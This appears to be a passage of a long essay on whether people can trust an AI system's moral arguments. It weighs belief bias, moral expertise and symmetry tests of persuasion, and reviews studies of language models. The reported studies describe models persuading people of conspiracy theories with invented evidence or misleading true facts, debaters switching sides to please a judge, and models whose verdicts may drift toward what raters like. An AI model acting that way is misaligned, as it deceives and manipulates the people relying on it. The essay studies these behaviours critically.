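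The standard demonstration is *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), in which 24 students read short passages written like newspaper articles and judged whether a conclusion followed, assuming that everything in the passage was true. One problem had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Its conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, is hard to believe but follows. Another problem used the same premises to conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true but does not follow.

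Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, ruled out several other explanations. The bias appeared even when students saw only the premises, and when the instructions stressed that they should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument. The ratios, calculated from those figures, show how much more often they accepted valid arguments than invalid ones.

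| Experiment | Believable: valid | Believable: invalid | Ratio | Unbelievable: valid | Unbelievable: invalid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 1.0 | 46% | 8% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 86% | 66% | 1.3 | 62% | 13% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 91% | 67% | 1.4 | 53% | 6% | 8.8 |

These likelihood ratios measure how strongly a student's acceptance of an argument supports the claim that it is valid. In the first experiment, acceptance of a believable conclusion gave no information about whether it followed from the premises, but acceptance of an unbelievable one was good evidence that it did. So if a citizen who already wants better treatment for fish calls the system's argument valid, other citizens learn little. They learn much more if someone who finds the conclusion ridiculous calls it valid. A sympathizer's judgment that the argument fails is also worth considering, because students in the third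 experiment rejected 33% of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions but only 9% of the valid ones.

Attending to the premises reduced the bias but did not remove it. Students who thought aloud and reasoned from the premises to the conclusion still accepted as valid 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalyzed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that people called arguments valid more readily when the conclusions were believable. On average, believability did not change their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though this varied with individual reasoning ability. On this account, a person has some sense of how well the premises support the conclusion and calls the argument valid if the support seems strong enough. A believable conclusion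 lowers that threshold, so the person accepts more invalid arguments as well as more valid ones.

Moral content produces the bias too. Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra (2025), in *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence*, tested 104 people, mostly young women. When a conclusion challenged sexist beliefs about such violence, participants accepted 95% of the valid arguments and 73% of the invalid ones. When the conclusion supported those beliefs, the figures were 54% and 32%, and for neutral subjects such as tropical birds they were 93% and 73%. Participants therefore accepted arguments whose conclusions most of them presumably welcomed about as often as neutral arguments, but accepted those with offensive conclusions about 40 percentage points less often, whether or not the arguments were valid. Agreement with the particular conclusion predicted these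 errors, but scores on a general questionnaire about sexism did not, although the researchers had expected them to.

The effect is sometimes smaller. In Massolo and Traversi (2025), *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, 111 Argentine students judged arguments about abortion. Working alone, they accepted valid arguments about equally often for either side (66% for their own and 65% for the other), but accepted 38% of invalid arguments for their own side and 23% of those for the other. Discussion in small groups raised overall accuracy from 67% to 77%, although groups were worse than individuals at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions they opposed.

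Paying people for correct answers and teaching them logic both look like weak remedies for biased reasoning. Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, found that payment did not remove the effect of people's politics. Čavojová and colleagues, in an earlier study of abortion arguments, found a bias that was modest overall but larger among students who had taken logic, according to a British Psychological Society summary quoted by the blog Liberal England (2018). It looks more promising to replace terms such as "fish" and "mammals" with meaningless letters before asking whether the conclusion follows, since Keller and colleagues found no effect of politics on arguments without political content. That should remove the bias but not ordinary mistakes, since participants in the study of sexual violence accepted nearly three-quarters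 of the invalid arguments even on neutral subjects.

### The moral credentials problem

If the inference holds and the biologists vouch for the facts, the citizens still have to judge the moral premise. They would struggle to identify an expert who could judge it for them. People who know no meteorology can recognize a good weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained, but they can't check by observation whether fish matter as much as pigs.

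The philosopher Michael Cholbi described this difficulty in 2007 as the credentials problem. Judging a supposed expert's advice requires already knowing the answers to hard moral questions, and anyone who knows them doesn't need the advice. The people who do need it therefore can't tell who is a moral expert, even if such experts exist.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and use it in giving advice. The expert must be a utilitarian if utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) is correct, and a Kantian if Kant's theory is correct. To recognize the fish advocate as an expert, the citizens would then have to know which theory is correct, which philosophers have debated for centuries. Cholbi also points out that someone can have much more moral knowledge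 than other people and still not be a source that others should trust. A system that knew the truth about fish but argued for whatever its operator assigned would be an example.

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that moral disagreement threatens moral knowledge. As Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, McGrath calls a belief controversial if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are in error than that you are. She argues that controversial beliefs, including moral ones, are not knowledge. She also argues that we usually identify experts by some independent check that is not itself in serious dispute, and that we have no such check for moral expertise. Even if one side of a moral dispute did have knowledge, outsiders could not tell which side it was. According to the podcast interview *Are there moral experts*, McGrath thinks moral expertise raises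 special challenges but is not suspect in principle.

King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replies that McGrath's key premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. Sherman, in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, argues that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably deny that their opponents are equally likely to be right. The main question is how often people really have "no more reason" to suspect the other side than their own. Some disagreement about fish could come from people who sell salmon or have never heard of the morphine experiments, and a citizen has reason to discount it. Ethicists who know the evidence and have no financial stake would still disagree. McGrath's argument seems to hold for that part of the dispute, even if it fails for others.

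### Strong and weak moral experts

*How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) distinguishes strong moral experts from weak ones. A strong expert knows the correct moral position and reliably infers important conclusions from it and the relevant facts, and so argues soundly. A weak expert knows a range of positions that philosophers think could be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. These arguments are valid, in a broad sense that includes good inductive reasoning, but the weak expert does not know which of them are sound. The weak expert's job is more modest than the one the credentials problem assumes, which is to supply the right moral answer.

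Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. A capable language model could plausibly be one too, and the citizens would have some way to confirm it, since a logician can check whether a conclusion follows from a position without knowing whether the position is true. A weak expert could tell the panel that if only animals' feelings count, equal suffering in a trout and a pig counts equally. If duties depend on an animal's relation to us, a farmed trout may have a stronger claim than a wild one. If biodiversity comes first, the effect of fish farms on nearby rivers may matter more than pain in the tanks. The citizens could then compare what each position would commit them to, including consequences they had not foreseen.

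They would still have to choose, and the system needs more than weak expertise to argue for a particular choice. Moving from "this follows if only feelings count" to "the city should do this" requires strong expertise.

Niv (2021), in *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, doubts that understanding moral problems can be neatly separated from judging them. All else being equal, someone who understands them better should also judge them better. That seems right for a person who studies a question in order to answer it. But all else may not be equal for an AI system, because post-training could improve its understanding of every position while also pushing its verdicts toward what raters like to hear.

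### Using one's own moral judgments

An optimistic reply is that hardly anyone is a novice about morality in Goldman's sense, because people have moral opinions and are used to relying on them. Cholbi grants that nearly everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or harming people and in favor of keeping promises. On Mintz-Woo's reading, Archard (2011) suggests in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* that moral philosophy draws heavily on common-sense morality. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), who believe that some AI systems could qualify as moral experts, point out in *Artificial moral experts* that people with a lifetime of moral practice are not "absolute laypeople". They add that people who aren't experts in reasoning can still recognize a good argument.

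The citizens can test the moral premise, though not the biology, by imagining a dog and a pig in equal pain and asking whether one pain matters more. Someone who thinks the dog's owner should do more for the dog has found a possible exception to the principle, or at least a reason to distinguish how much pain matters from who must relieve it. This test works well when an argument starts from something the citizens accept and leads to something they had never considered, as it may with fish.

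Laypeople's moral judgments are a less reliable test of an argument when its conclusion offends those judgments. Suppose the system extends its argument to wild fish. In many species, most of the young starve or get eaten soon after hatching. If their suffering counts equally, the system argues, the city should drain the lake in its park so that fewer are born. Nearly all the citizens find this absurd. They could reason that since the conclusion is false and the argument is valid, a premise must be false. This reasoning is valid and may be the right response here, but a slaveholder could have used it to reject the argument for abolition. People who accept moral advice only when they already agree with it can't use it to correct their moral mistakes.

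Suppose the citizens would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly on their own, the system would answer 90 correctly, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 26 questions, and the system would be right on 18 of those, or 69%, so the citizens should lean toward its answer when it rejects one of their judgments. If the system answered only 70 correctly, they would disagree on 38 questions, and it would be right on 14, or 37%, so they should lean away from its answer. The credentials problem is that the citizens have no way to find out which case they are in.

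They might try to infer it from how often the system agrees with them. It would agree on 74 questions in the first case and 62 in the second, so frequent agreement would be a good sign. Rodríguez-López and Rueda similarly say that people can identify moral experts by how often those experts answer moral questions correctly. But the inference requires the system's errors to be independent of people's own. A system that learned from human ratings may agree with people because agreement earned high ratings. It would then agree about as often on familiar questions however bad its judgment was on new ones.

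McGrath's argument also limits the optimistic reply. The citizens' judgments are most secure where nearly everyone shares them, as with needless cruelty, and least secure where informed people disagree, as they are likely to over a proposal to change how the city treats animals. If the only party that disagrees with the citizens is a system whose operator chose its conclusion, its disagreement gives them no reason to doubt their judgment. But if thoughtful people without such instructions also accept the argument about wild fish, the citizens' sense that it is absurd is not enough to show that it is wrong.

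The citizens can still compare how sure they are of each belief. The argument shows that the two beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up. Someone who is far more certain that the city should keep its lake than that equal suffering always matters equally can reasonably restrict the principle. A skilled persuader can influence that choice, for instance by describing starving young fish at length and mentioning the lake only as "an ornamental water feature".

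### What "correct" could mean

So far the discussion has assumed that a moral premise can be right or wrong, but philosophers disagree about what that means. Moral realism, as Singh defines it, combines three claims: moral statements can be true or false, some are true, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. For a realist, either equal suffering matters equally in a fish and a pig or it doesn't, whatever the citizens, the raters or philosophers believe. This is the hardest version of the problem, because everyone could agree and still be wrong. The likelihood ratio of a winning moral argument then has a definite value, but the city cannot measure it without an independent source of moral answers.

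Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on a procedure or a practical point of view. On one version, correct principles are those that reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions. On another, a moral claim is correct for a person if it follows from their own values once they have thought those values through with full information. Either way, the city could learn something by bringing the citizens closer to the ideal conditions. It could give them more facts and time, let them hear objections, and see whether the approval the system won on the first day lasts. An argument that persuades people only when they are hurried would then count as misleading. But somebody has to choose the conditions, and fish can't take part in an agreement. A constructivist has to decide whether and how to represent them, which is close to the panel's original question.

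For a non-cognitivist, the sentence "a fish's suffering matters as much as a pig's" expresses an attitude, such as a resolve to treat the two alike, rather than describing a fact. No moral claim is then true in the ordinary sense, so no argument with a moral premise can be sound in that sense. Some non-cognitivists reply that to call a moral claim true is just to endorse it. They also need a new account of validity, for instance that someone who accepts a valid argument's premises and rejects its conclusion has attitudes that clash. The citizens could still do much of their work, because they could still check whether they were misled about nociceptors, whether their attitudes conflict with one another, and whether they regret letting the system change their minds in the way it did.

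Rodríguez-López and Rueda observe that even subjective judgments can be better or worse, as in film criticism, and that some philosophers locate moral expertise in the ability to justify one's judgments coherently. If those philosophers are right, arguing well is part of being a moral expert and not just a sign of it, which narrows the gap between seeming right and being right but doesn't close it. Two systems could give equally coherent justifications for opposite verdicts on the fish, and the kitchens would still have to decide what to buy.

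### Deferring to a reliable source

Even if the citizens could somehow establish that the system was reliable about morality, some philosophers would object to their deferring to it. According to Mintz-Woo's summary, Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people who believe or act merely on someone else's moral testimony do not get full moral credit. Mintz-Woo attributes a stronger claim to a later paper of hers, that beliefs formed this way never count as knowledge, even if beliefs formed on other kinds of testimony do. The first objection would apply to a citizen who votes for the fish only because the system recommended it. The vote may be correct, but the citizen can't explain why or say whether the same reasons apply to shrimp.

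The objection applies to Goldman's cue, since a citizen who accepts a moral premise because the advocate performed well is deferring to the advocate. If Hills is right, dialectical superiority is the wrong basis for accepting a moral premise, however high its likelihood ratio, though it could still help citizens judge the biological claims.

Defenders of deference answer that a person's own reasoning may be the less trustworthy source. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows they are bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If they weighed the colleague's word against their own impressions, they would only bring their errors back in. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, adds that people who worry about bias in their moral judgment cannot rely on further reflection to remove it, since the reflection may be biased too. The citizens are in a similar position if they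 enjoy eating fish. Joseph Raz makes the general point that someone who sometimes overrules a more reliable authority keeps their own error rate in those cases.

All these replies assume that people already know which source is reliable. Lackey objects to treating even an established expert as an authority whose word replaces all other reasons for belief. Someone who treated a pastor as a moral authority in this way would have to believe him if he said that women are morally inferior to men, despite everything they knew to the contrary. She prefers to think of experts as advisers. On that model, the citizens could give the system's recommendation some weight without discarding their own evidence, and an outrageous recommendation would count against the system.

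Moral credit seems less important for the panel than for a person deciding how to live. If fish do suffer, their welfare depends on what the kitchens buy, not on whether the voters deserve praise. Archard rejects several standard arguments against the existence of moral expertise, including those from disagreement and from the difficulty of identifying experts, but he still thinks that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want the public to defer to them. This concern applies to the panel more directly than moral credit does, because twelve people are deciding for a whole city. Residents who ask why the hospital has stopped serving salmon can dispute a claim about fish pain or a principle about equal suffering, but they have little to dispute if they are told only that the system argued better than its opponent.

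## Testing whether the same AI can persuade people of either side

Residents who dislike the panel's decision could also ask whether the same system would have persuaded the twelve citizens to make the opposite one. The city can test this, even though it cannot check who is right about the moral question. In a symmetry test, researchers randomly assign the same arguer to each side of a question and measure whether it persuades people equally well for both. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did something similar with an AI judge and arithmetic problems. Other researchers have run tests with human participants, using conspiracy theories and moral dilemmas.

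### Running the test

Suppose the city wants to test its advocate on the principle that equal suffering matters equally in a fish and a pig. It could take these steps:

1. Recruit several hundred undecided residents, for example people who rate their agreement between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They have room to move in either direction.
2. For each resident, pick at random whether the system argues for the principle or against it, and keep its other instructions the same.
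3. Ask for the resident's rating just before and just after the conversation.
4. Compare the average rise among people who heard the case for the principle with the average fall among people who heard the case against it. Also count how many people moved a long way.
5. Ask everyone again a few weeks later, without another conversation, to see how much of each shift has lasted.

The random choice in the second step is easy to get wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an act was from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot was told to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5, and only people at exactly 5 got a random direction. But people who give an extreme rating one day tend to give a milder one the next, so some ratings would move toward the middle without any persuasion. A comparison group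 can show how large that movement is, but not whether the chatbot could have moved the same people the other way.

The city should also have some residents talk with the system about an unrelated subject, to measure how much agreement changes without any argument about the principle. Suppose agreement rises by 14 points after the case for the principle and falls by 12 after the case against, but would have fallen by 4 anyway because people grew more doubtful when asked twice. The system then moved people 18 points toward the principle and only 8 away from it, even though the raw changes were nearly equal.

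### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,996 Americans, 2,724 of them in the first three. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated a one-sentence version of it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. They then had a written conversation with a language model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

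An AI fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the researchers knew which side was right for nearly all of them. By contrast, nobody knows whether the principle about fish is right.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards left. The median conversation lasted about five minutes. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 1-point advantage for the case against to a 4-point advantage for the case in favor. The second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, had similar results, so the model gained no clear advantage on average from being right.

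The truth may have had an advantage in producing large changes of belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, which was nearly always the true side, moved at least 40 points toward the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favor. The later experiments showed the same pattern. But the scale could explain some of the difference, because someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by 40. Since the average starting belief was 55, the scale probably ruled out a large rise for more people than a large fall.

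The experiments had no group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier studies, in which such groups hardly changed their beliefs. According to Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news report, the journal *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the best known of these studies because of a data error. Its authors found the error themselves and maintain that the main result still holds after recalculation.

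A city that copied the design would have to test the advocate on many other residents before the panel met, because the twelve citizens alone would be too few. In the first experiment, the estimated difference between the two shifts had a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If residents varied as much as those participants, the margin would be about 4 points in a test with 400 people. With only the twelve citizens, six on each side, it would be about 24 points, which is larger than either shift.

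Other evidence suggests that truth helps a persuader, though less when the persuader is an AI system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims persuaded people more than false ones in conversation, but not when people received only a hint. In one experiment, the advantage was statistically significant for human persuaders but not for AI ones. The researchers suggest that people find it hard, mentally or socially, to argue well for something they believe is false. Goldman's cue may be useful partly because of this difficulty, which a language model may not share.

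### When the false side seems stronger

Participants in the conspiracy experiments also rated the strength of the model's arguments from 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (extremely strong). In the first experiment, the arguments for the theories averaged 4.11 and the arguments against them averaged 3.84, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (*d* = 0.33). Each participant heard only one side, so the ratings show how strong the arguments seemed to people who had not heard the model argue the opposite.

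They can still give a rough likelihood ratio. Assume that both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and draw one rating at random from each. The gap between them averages 0.33 standard deviations, and because the two variances add, the gap has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the argument for the conspiracy has the higher rating is then

Φ(0.33/√2) = Φ(0.23) ≈ 0.59

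where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The false side would seem stronger in about 59% of pairs and the true side in about 41%. The likelihood ratio for the better-seeming side is 0.41/0.59, or about 0.7, so seeming stronger counts slightly against a side.

The calculation treats every theory as false, and nearly all of them were. It also ignores ties, which would be common on a five-point scale, and it pairs ratings that different people gave to different theories. Someone who heard both sides of the same dispute might compare them quite differently.

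A more serious problem is that the false side was almost always the side arguing for a conspiracy. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the model arguing in favor was partly agreeing with them. They found it less adversarial and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale). They might have been equally impressed by a surprising claim that was true. If so, the ratio of 0.7 measures how people respond to novel claims they half believe, and it would not apply to other false claims. The case for fish is new to many people, and its novelty could make it seem stronger than it is, even if it is correct.

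The second experiment gave a similar difference in ratings (*d* = 0.28). But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, excluding conversations in which the model had not argued as instructed, they reported that people rated the debunking side 0.23 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of strength, informativeness, cooperativeness and impartiality. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract and its first two experiments. If correct, it would give a ratio of about 1.3. With either result, how strong an argument seemed was poor evidence that its conclusion was true.

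### Requiring accurate arguments

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people but to "always use accurate and truthful arguments." In the fourth, they returned to the original instructions, which allowed invented evidence, and tested four newer models that were among the most capable at the time. The table shows the results for every model that usually argued as instructed. The last column gives the share of pro-conspiracy claims that the fact-checker scored as false.

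| Model | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half but had little effect on the fall in belief. Part of the reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was told to do so accurately, often because it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as the standard version did.

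It still had some effect, mostly through true statements. In the first two experiments too, the most accurate quarter of the conversations arguing for a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points. A model can mislead without lying by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. If the fish advocate did this, a city clerk who looked up every study it cited would find nothing wrong.

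The fourth model in the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models also had their developers' standard safeguards, but they followed the instruction 88% to 97% of the time, so this resistance depended on the developer.

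Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then learned that the AI might have misled them, and talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior after GPT-4o made its case with invented evidence, then dropped to 10% after the correction. In the first experiment, corrections lowered average belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correcting model had the whole transcript, including the persuader's instructions, which a panel may never see. Because all of these participants received corrections, nobody could measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise.

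People were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued in favor, the share who would post in support rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because people worry about spreading something false.

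The city might therefore consider asking the citizens to sign a public statement of their reasons, but concern for their reputations would push them toward whatever view is respectable. That view is usually true when the subject is conspiracy theories, but it could be merely customary when the subject is the treatment of animals.

### One model, two moral theories

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, come closest to testing whether the same AI can persuade people of either side of a moral question. They built two advisers from GPT-4o, one that reasoned as a utilitarian and one that reasoned from deontology, the view that morality means following rules and duties, so that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better outcome. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the advisers and, after each discussion, decided on their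 own whether the proposed act was appropriate.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a larger benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify it, and both theories reject it. By comparing a person's answers to the two sets, researchers can score the two leanings separately. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced this method, called process dissociation, in 2013:

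*U* = P(reject the harm when the benefit is small) − P(reject the harm when the benefit is large)

*D* = P(reject the harm when the benefit is large) / (1 − *U*)

*U* measures a person's utilitarian leaning, which is how much their answers depend on the outcome. *D* measures their deontological leaning, which is how often they reject harm when the outcome doesn't determine their answer. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten small-benefit dilemmas and four of the ten large-benefit ones has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8. A person can score high on both.

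The first study recruited 160 people, of whom 124 completed it and gave usable answers. They answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a randomly assigned adviser a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The table gives average scores on a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

| Adviser | Leaning | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
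| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each adviser raised people's leaning toward its own moral theory by a little over 0.8 and did not significantly change their leaning toward the other. Two weeks later, about 70% of the deontological increase and 80% of the utilitarian increase remained. The two increases are on different measures, so their similar size may not mean the advisers were equally persuasive. But the same model, given different principles, clearly moved similar people toward rival moral theories.

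Everyone in this study talked with one of the two advisers, so the only comparison without AI was each person's own first set of answers. The study therefore can't show how much people would have changed just from seeing the dilemmas twice. Repetition alone can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions, because the researchers assigned people to advisers at random. The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than it looks, because people saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and some may have remembered what they decided after talking to the adviser. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

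The second study did have a control group. Its 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with the deontological adviser, discussed them with the utilitarian adviser, or answered alone. The deontological adviser's group scored higher than the control group on deontological leaning and lower on utilitarian leaning. The utilitarian adviser's group differed from the control group only in scoring higher on utilitarian leaning. Because no group talked with a neutral chatbot, the study cannot separate the effects of the advisers' principles from the effects of having any conversation at all.

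Afterward, all three groups imagined that their local government was considering eleven new policies that the advisers had never mentioned, such as mandatory vaccination, a ban on private firearms and legal euthanasia. They rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The researchers then estimated how much each adviser changed these ratings through the leaning it had raised. The deontological adviser lowered voting intentions for all eleven policies in this way and agreement with ten, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The utilitarian adviser had no significant effect of this kind.

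These figures come from a statistical model of one path of influence. The researchers randomly assigned the advisers but not the leanings, so something else associated with a deontological leaning could be responsible. They suggest that people who have become more concerned about breaking moral rules are less willing to endorse a change that might break one. This fits the odd mixture of policies that lost support, which included both abortion rights and the torture of terrorists. If they are right, a system could make the twelve citizens less likely to approve the change for fish just by discussing unrelated dilemmas with them beforehand.

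### Arguing for a side the model already favors

In these experiments, the researchers told the model what to argue. A model might be more persuasive when it argues for a view it would have expressed anyway. If so, its persuasiveness could at least be a clue to what it "believes". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four language models 300 questions, most of them moral, repeated and reworded each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then took part in debates and consultancies judged by a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

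All four models won more often when they argued for the answer they had given earlier. Carro and colleagues take this as support for a central assumption behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the judge already favoured the same answers as the debaters. One question asked whether a personal trainer should exaggerate their qualifications when a client asks about them. The debaters had answered no, and a judge that learned from similar text would probably say no as well. Arguing for honesty would then be easier for either model, whatever it "believed". When the researchers repeated a question with different debaters or sides, the judge gave the same answer 78% to 86% of the time, and they acknowledge that its prior views probably played a large part. A better test would take two models that disagree about a question and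 have both argue for the same answer.

To measure apparent quality separately from persuasiveness, the study had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments the same debater had made on opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument that contradicted the debater's earlier answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though debaters won less often when arguing that side. Both judges were AI systems, so neither result shows how people would respond.

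The debaters' choice of side is more worrying for the panel. Before some of the debates and consultancies, the researchers described a judge whose character clashed with a model's earlier answer, then let the model choose which answer to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would like, but rarely switched without such a description. If the fish advocate knew that most of the citizens kept pets, its decision to argue for animals might reflect its audience more than its own assessment of the question.

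### Reading the result when no moral answer is agreed

Suppose the city runs the test on the principle about equal suffering, and the system moves residents equally far in both directions. The system is then as persuasive for the wrong side as for the right one, so a citizen who finds it persuasive has learned only which side it was arguing. The city can conclude this without knowing which side is right.

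An asymmetric result is harder to interpret. Suppose the system wins over 40 of 100 undecided residents when it argues for the principle and 20 of 100 when it argues against. The likelihood ratio, which compares how readily residents accept the right side and the wrong side, is 2 if the principle is correct and 0.5 if it is mistaken. The residents might be responding to good moral reasons, or they might just like to think of themselves as kind to animals. Fact-checks could settle which it was for conspiracy theories, but the city has no comparable check for the principle.

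The difference might come from the developer's policy rather than from the residents. A developer could train a model to resist arguing that animal suffering matters less, much as GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracies. The test would then show a large advantage for the side favoring fish. The city can check for this by reading the transcripts and comparing only the conversations in which the system really argued for its assigned side.

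Following up weeks later doesn't show which moral arguments were good either, because the effects of bad ones may also last. In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, people still leaned toward deontology or utilitarianism two weeks later, depending on which adviser they had talked to. If the two theories really conflict, at least one group had kept a change for the worse.

One side can have better reasons even if the AI persuades people equally well of both. A citizen who has looked up the morphine experiments still has that evidence, however well the system could have argued that fish feel nothing. But the citizen can no longer count being persuaded as further evidence. Equal averages can also hide differences, such as the very large shifts that were more common when GPT-4o argued against conspiracies.

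The result would be easier to interpret if the test used settled facts. If the system persuaded residents equally well that lidocaine calms an injured trout and that it doesn't, the citizens would have good reason to distrust feeling convinced about other points of fish biology. If it was more persuasive when arguing for the true claim, that would be reassuring about biology but might not carry over to the moral principle. A false claim about lidocaine can conflict with other things the hearer knows about painkillers, but a mistaken moral principle may be consistent with everything the hearer believes. It would be hard to test the system on moral questions with agreed answers instead, because few residents are undecided about, for example, whether a hospital kitchen may lie to patients about allergens.

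## Finding out what listeners respond to

A symmetry test can show that the advocate persuades residents whichever side it argues, but not why. They may be weighing its reasons, but they may also be trusting whoever they think wrote the text, enjoying the style, or assuming that a case with thirty facts is better than one with three. The city needs to know which, because people who respond mainly to style will accept a mistake if it is well written.

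Asking them is unreliable. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that an AI system's advice moved people's answers to moral dilemmas, although most of them said it had made no difference. A better method is to change one feature of an argument, leave the rest alone, and decide at random who reads which version. For the case about fish, the city could make these changes:

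| To test the response to | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Replace the reasons with a neutral restatement of the question | The recommendation, the length and the named author |
| Source | Say that a biologist wrote it, or that an AI system did | Every word of the argument |
| Past record | Let people first see the system give good or bad advice on other subjects | The argument about fish |
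| Style | Rewrite it in plainer or more polished language | Every claim and reason, in the same order |
| Volume | Cut twenty factual claims to five, chosen at random | The recommendation and the share of claims that are true |

The third column is the hardest part. Adding a reason also makes a text longer, so the version without the reason needs padding. Style is even harder to isolate. Changing "the fish struggle for air" to "the fish exhibit respiratory distress" makes the text sound more scientific, and some readers will take the new wording as a stronger claim.

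### The number of factual claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on what makes AI systems persuasive. In it, 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, and 76,977 UK adults took part. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

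Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Telling the model about the listener's views, age or politics added only about 0.4 points. Post-training and instructions had larger effects, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively.

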